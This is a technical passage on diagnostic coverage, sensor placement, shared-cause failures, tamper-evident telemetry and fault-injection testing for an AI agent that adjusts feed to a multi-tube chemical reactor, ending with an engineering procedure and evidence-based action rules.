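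Diagnostic coverage can be high even when it leaves out the fault that matters most to an agent's decision. Suppose that of every 1,000 dangerous faults in a reactor, 990 affect the pump or the valves and set off an alarm, and ten are blocked channels that nothing reveals. Diagnostic coverage calculated this way is 99%, which is in the top band. But the agent raises the feed only when no alarm is sounding. Any dangerous fault present then is a blocked channel, unless it began too recently to have set off an alarm, and extra feed makes a blocked channel worse. IFA warns of a similar gap in safety controls, where average coverage can meet the requirement even though some parts have no diagnostics.

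The percentage can also fall when a system becomes safer. Suppose part A fails dangerously 90 times in a thousand years and tests detect 99% of its failures, while part B fails ten times and tests detect 60%. The average is 95%, and 4.9 failures go undetected. Replacing A with a part that fails a tenth as often reduces the undetected failures to 4.1 but lowers the average to 78%. This paradox, which IFA mentions, is a reason to set requirements for each row of the table and to use the overall percentage only as a rough summary.

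One rule from machine safety that applies well to agents is that detecting a failure counts only if something then makes the machine safe. Lundteigen reclassifies a detected failure as undetected if it does not trigger an automatic move to a safe state. By that rule, the high temperatures displayed at Tosco would not have counted as detection, because depressurising the reactors depended on someone deciding to do it.

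The other rule concerns how often to test. IFA considers it sufficient to test a single-channel control at least 100 times as often as its safety function is needed. An agent that raises the feed once a day would then need a check about every 14 minutes, which is too slow for a tube that reaches its limit in ten minutes. IFA also accepts a test run when the safety function is needed, if it finishes in time to prevent the harm. This suits an agent better because it can read all the tubes just before it acts.

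Testing more often cannot make up for a test that misses some failures. *Safety*, an article on industrial safety systems, separates the failures that a periodic test finds from those that stay hidden for the equipment's whole life. If a sensor has a 2% chance of failing each year, a 20-year life and a yearly test that finds 90% of failures, it is out of action about 2.9% of the time on average. Monthly tests reduce this only to 2.1%, because the failures that the test cannot find keep the sensor out of action 2.0% of the time.

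### Choosing where to put sensors

When the table has rows without evidence, engineers may have to add sensors, and they want the cheapest set that fills the gaps. Raghuraj, Bhushan and Rengaswamy (1999), in *Locating sensors in complex chemical plants based on fault diagnostic observability criteria*, drew a map of causes and effects in a plant and used it to find which variables each fault would disturb. They then chose sensors so that every fault disturbed at least one measured variable. Mathematicians call this a *set cover* problem. Kolluri, Bajaj and Bhushan, in *Sensor Network Design for Efficient Fault Diagnosis and Signed Digraph Update*, write it as

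minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ dᵥⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every fault v.

Here cⱼ is the cost of sensor j, xⱼ is 1 if the engineers install it and 0 otherwise, and dᵥⱼ is 1 if fault v affects sensor j and 0 otherwise. To tell two faults apart, engineers can add a condition that at least one installed sensor responds to exactly one of them.

Finding the smallest set of sensors that covers every fault can take too long for a large plant, so engineers often use a "greedy" search, which repeatedly adds the sensor that covers the most remaining faults. This usually works well but can choose more sensors than necessary. Suppose sensor A covers faults 1, 2, 4 and 5, sensor B covers 1, 2 and 3, and sensor C covers 4, 5 and 6. The greedy search picks A first, then has to add B for fault 3 and C for fault 6, although B and C alone cover all six faults.

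Krysander and Frisk (2008), in *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis*, find every set of sensors that meets a requirement and has no unnecessary sensors. Their small example has five variables, x₁ to x₅, and four faults. Each fault enters at x₃, x₄ or x₅, and its effects pass through x₂ to x₁.

| Requirement | Sets with no sensor to spare |
|---|---|
| Detect every fault | x₁ alone; x₂ alone; x₃ and x₄ |
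| Also tell faults apart as far as possible | Any two of x₁ to x₄, except x₁ with x₂ |
| Also allow for faults in the new sensors | Nine sets, such as two sensors on x₁ and one on x₃ |

Two of the four faults enter the same equation, so no set of sensors can tell them apart.

One sensor is enough to detect every fault in this example because x₁ is downstream of everything. Krysander and Frisk note that their method gives only best-case results, since it uses which variables appear in which equations and ignores the numbers. On the 100-tube reactor, the same reasoning would lead to a single thermometer in the outlet pipe, because heat from every tube reaches it. But that thermometer would read close to the mean, which one hot tube barely changes. Engineers should therefore set dᵥⱼ to 1 only if the fault would move the sensor's reading well beyond its noise, and soon enough. *Optimal Sensor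 Placement for Fault Diagnosis* (Islam, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2013) accounts for both the size of a fault's effects and the time they take to spread.

Suppose the reactor's owner can afford only ten thermometers. If each responds only to its own tube, they cover 10 of the 100 tubes. If each also responds to the six tubes around it, they can cover up to 70, but only if none is at the edge and no two respond to the same tube. Covering all 100 tubes would take at least 15 such thermometers.

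The figure of 70 tubes depends on what the agent has to prevent. Suppose a thermometer's reading rises by a tenth as much as the temperature of a hot neighbouring tube. Its alarm, set at a rise of 8.4 °C, would sound only when the neighbour was 84 °C too hot, about 17 minutes after the blockage. The neighbour would then be at 434 °C, above its 400 °C limit but still 13 minutes from bursting. The ten thermometers therefore cover 70 tubes if the agent has to prevent a burst at the current feed rate, but only ten if it has to keep tubes within the limit.

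Partial coverage may not help with a particular decision. With the odds and losses used earlier for the reactor, a clean reading from 70 tubes would leave about one chance in 3,500 of a hot tube. The agent needs that chance to be below one in 10,000 before it raises the feed, so it would still have to hold. The thermometers would allow it to raise the feed only if they covered about 90 tubes or more. An owner who cannot afford that many might do better to buy none and keep the feed where it is, unless the readings are also useful for maintenance or for deciding when to cut the feed.

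### Spare sensors and shared causes

Thermometers fail, so the agent needs a rule for missing readings. At the same odds, it could tolerate about ten missing readings, but only if hot tubes were no more likely than others to lose their readings. At Tosco, extreme heat itself turned readings into zeros. A cautious designer would let the agent raise the feed only when all 100 tubes have a working thermometer. If each thermometer is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 work only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

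Bhushan and Rengaswamy, in *Lexicographic Optimization Based Sensor Network Design for Robust Fault Diagnosis*, build spare sensors into the placement problem. For each fault, they calculate the probability that it occurs and stays undetected:

U = f × s₁ × s₂ × …,

where f is the probability of the fault and each s is the probability that one of the sensors that would reveal it has failed. They then judge the whole network by its worst fault, which avoids the weakness of an average.

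They tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman plant, with 61 possible measurements and 15 faults that the network had to tell apart. Five sensors, costing 2,100 units, reduced the worst value of U to 1 in 100,000. Ten sensors, two on each of five variables, cost twice as much and reduced it to 1 in 100 million. Two of the faults had uncertain probabilities, and adding a sixth sensor to the cheaper network, for another 100 units, kept the worst value at 1 in 100,000 even if both were certain to happen. But U does not reflect how much harm each fault does, and *Development of a Utility Function for Sensor Networks* concludes that some faults are more valuable to detect than others.

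Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if sensors fail independently. Two thermometers on one tube may share a power supply, a batch of faulty parts or a technician who calibrated both wrongly. Engineers describe such shared failures with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a sensor's failures that come from a shared cause and also disable its partner. The table applies this factor to the reactor, assuming that thermometers on different tubes still fail independently.

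| Thermometers on each tube | Time with a working thermometer on every tube |
|---|---|
| One | 37% |
| Two, with no shared failures | 99% |
| Two, with a beta factor of 2% | 97% |
| Two, with a beta factor of 10% | 90% |

At a beta factor of 10%, both thermometers on a tube are out at the same time about 11 times as often as they would be if they failed independently. IFA considers the benefit of redundancy almost entirely lost at that level but accepts 2%. That judgment seems too strict for this use, because both thermometers are still out only about a ninth as often as a single thermometer would be. Engineers can take beta factors from field records, and *PDS data handbook* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) revised its values using more recent operating experience.

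Few engineers can measure the beta factor of a new design, so the machine safety standard that IFA describes uses a 100-point checklist. A design gets 25 points for protection against contamination and electrical interference, 20 for using different technologies or physical principles, and 15 for separating the signal paths. Five other measures account for the remaining 40 points. A design needs at least 65 points, and a measure that is only partly in place earns no points.

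When an AI agent relies on the readings, all 200 thermometers may send them through one program that writes the state summary, a shared cause of failure that is easy to overlook. If that program freezes or converts high temperatures to zeros, the agent can't rely on any of the thermometers, and adding another hundred would not help. A second route to the agent, with its own software, would help more.

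### Records that distinguish health from silence

The agent also needs to know when evidence has stopped arriving. As Lundteigen explains, European law requires machines with wireless controls to stop automatically when they do not receive the correct signal, including when the connection is lost. Cloud services often have no such rule. If an agent searches a server's records for errors and finds none, the server may be healthy or the records may have been lost in transit.

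He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. (Telemetry is the measurements and event records a system sends out.) Each source numbers its records in order, groups them into batches, adds a digital fingerprint of the previous batch to each one, and signs it. A collector checks the batches as they arrive and regularly saves the latest record number separately. When the agent asks about a time period, another program checks the stored records and attaches one of four labels to the answer.

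| Label | What the program found |
|---|---|
| Complete | The numbers run without a break up to the separately saved one, and every signature is valid |
| Gap | Some numbers in the middle are missing |
| Truncated | The records stop before the separately saved number |
| Tampered | A signature or fingerprint does not match |

He and Yu prove that if the label is "complete" and the search finds no error, the trusted instruments observed and accepted no such error in that period. This does not establish that no error occurred. An unbroken series of readings of the reactor's mean temperature would be labeled "complete" even while tube 37 was at 450 °C. So would correctly signed readings sent every minute from a thermometer stuck at 350 °C. The label covers only the delivery of evidence, so the coverage table has to show which errors the instruments could have detected.

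He and Yu tested the design on two simulated online businesses with 120 inserted faults. In 60 further trials, they asked agents whether a healthy service had failed during a problem nearby. The agents wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases with ordinary records and in none with the new design. When He and Yu cut network connections in 30 trials, the program marked the records as incomplete every time, reporting a gap in 28 trials and truncation in two.

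The labels may not explain the whole fall from 26.7% to zero. The new design also gave the agents shorter and better organised records, and no version had the new format without the labels. The main agents used language models from 2024, and current models might make fewer mistakes with ordinary records. The 30 network trials are better evidence of the labels' own effect.

The shorter records also help because full coverage can overload an agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average investigation fell from 34,180 tokens to 3,820, and a combined score for finding faults and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Much of the token reduction came from a program that selected the affected service and its near neighbours. That selection is another observation map and could leave out a more distant fault, although He and Yu's program marks where dependencies extend beyond the part of the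 system it can observe.

They also prove that no summary that discards information can answer every question about the original records. If two different records produce the same summary, nobody can reliably tell from the summary alone which record it came from. They therefore store every accepted record in full and treat summaries as views of it. This lets an agent retrieve a detail that nobody expected it to need, but only if it has permission to query the store.

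### Testing coverage with inserted faults

Engineers can test a coverage table's predictions by creating local faults. For the reactor, the easiest method is to replace tube 37's signal with one that rises by 5 °C a minute. The engineers then check that the rise reaches the agent's input within two minutes, that the input identifies the tube, and that the agent refuses to raise the feed. This tests the software and the agent, but not whether a hot tube warms its thermometer. To test that, engineers can partly close one coolant channel while the reactor runs at low feed, or apply a small heater to the tube.

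If the table is too long to test completely, engineers can draw rows at random. If the evidence reveals all of 59 randomly chosen faults, they can be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 95%. To show coverage of at least 99% with the same confidence, they need 299 faults without a miss. The reactor has only 202 pairs, so its engineers could test every one. They should also include healthy runs, to catch an agent that always refuses.

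The reverse test removes one kind of evidence at a time, as Zhu and Pu did with agents' traces. Removing the reactor's instruments one at a time would show which one the agent depends on most. It might also show that the agent ignores a reading that the table lists as evidence.

### A procedure for engineers

An engineer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose one action and limit its size, for example "raise the feed by no more than 2% at a time".
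2. List the faults that would make it harmful, using a hazard analysis, maintenance records and accidents at similar plants. IFA notes that the number of theoretically possible faults has no limit, so the engineer has to leave some out and should write down why.
3. For each fault and location, enter the evidence, its delay and the oldest usable reading. Write "none" where there is no evidence.
4. Follow each reading from the instrument to the agent's input. If a program averages it away, cuts it off or delays it too long, change the entry to "none".
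5. Fill the gaps in order of cost. Adding the hottest tube's temperature to the state summary costs almost nothing if the thermometers exist. A probe before each action comes next, and then new sensors. If all of these cost more than the action is worth, withdraw the agent's permission to take it.
6. Look for shared causes, including the software that writes the state summary.
7. Insert faults and remove evidence, and correct the table where the results disagree with it.
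8. Decide what the agent may do when evidence drops out, and have a separate program with fixed rules enforce it.
9. Repeat the work after any change to the plant, its instruments, the summary or the agent's model.

For the reactor, the rules in step 8 might be these:

| Evidence available | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Complete readings from all 100 tubes, none older than 8 minutes | Raise, hold or cut the feed |
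| A few tubes have no usable reading | Hold or cut the feed, and request the readings |
| Most tubes have no usable reading | Cut the feed |
| The furnace reading is missing too | Nothing; operators and conventional controls take over |

One line in the state summary is enough to support these rules, such as "100 of 100 tubes read in the last minute; hottest is tube 37, 100 °C above the median." Pooled measurements could similarly shorten the input. The agent should still be able to request every reading.

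These rules can reduce output. A single broken thermometer would stop the agent from raising the feed until someone replaced it, and managers would be under pressure to relax the rule. If they record how often each rule blocks an action and what the lost output is worth, they can better decide whether to relax the rule or add a second thermometer.

Faults that nobody listed are the hardest to allow for. Under these rules, the agent could raise the feed despite a hot spot near the end of a tube, even with a complete set of readings. That fault is in the table with "none" beside it, so the engineer knows about the gap and can add a sensor or accept the risk. The engineer has no such warning about a fault missing from the table. General checks such as SPE, which respond to any unusual pattern in the readings, can catch some of these unlisted faults, and automatic trips that work independently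 of the agent can limit the harm from others.

Engineers can roughly estimate how much the table leaves out by setting aside some past incidents before they write it. If 3 of 20 set-aside incidents match no row, the table probably misses about 15% of the faults that cause incidents at plants of that kind, though with only 20 incidents the true share could easily be 5% or 35%.
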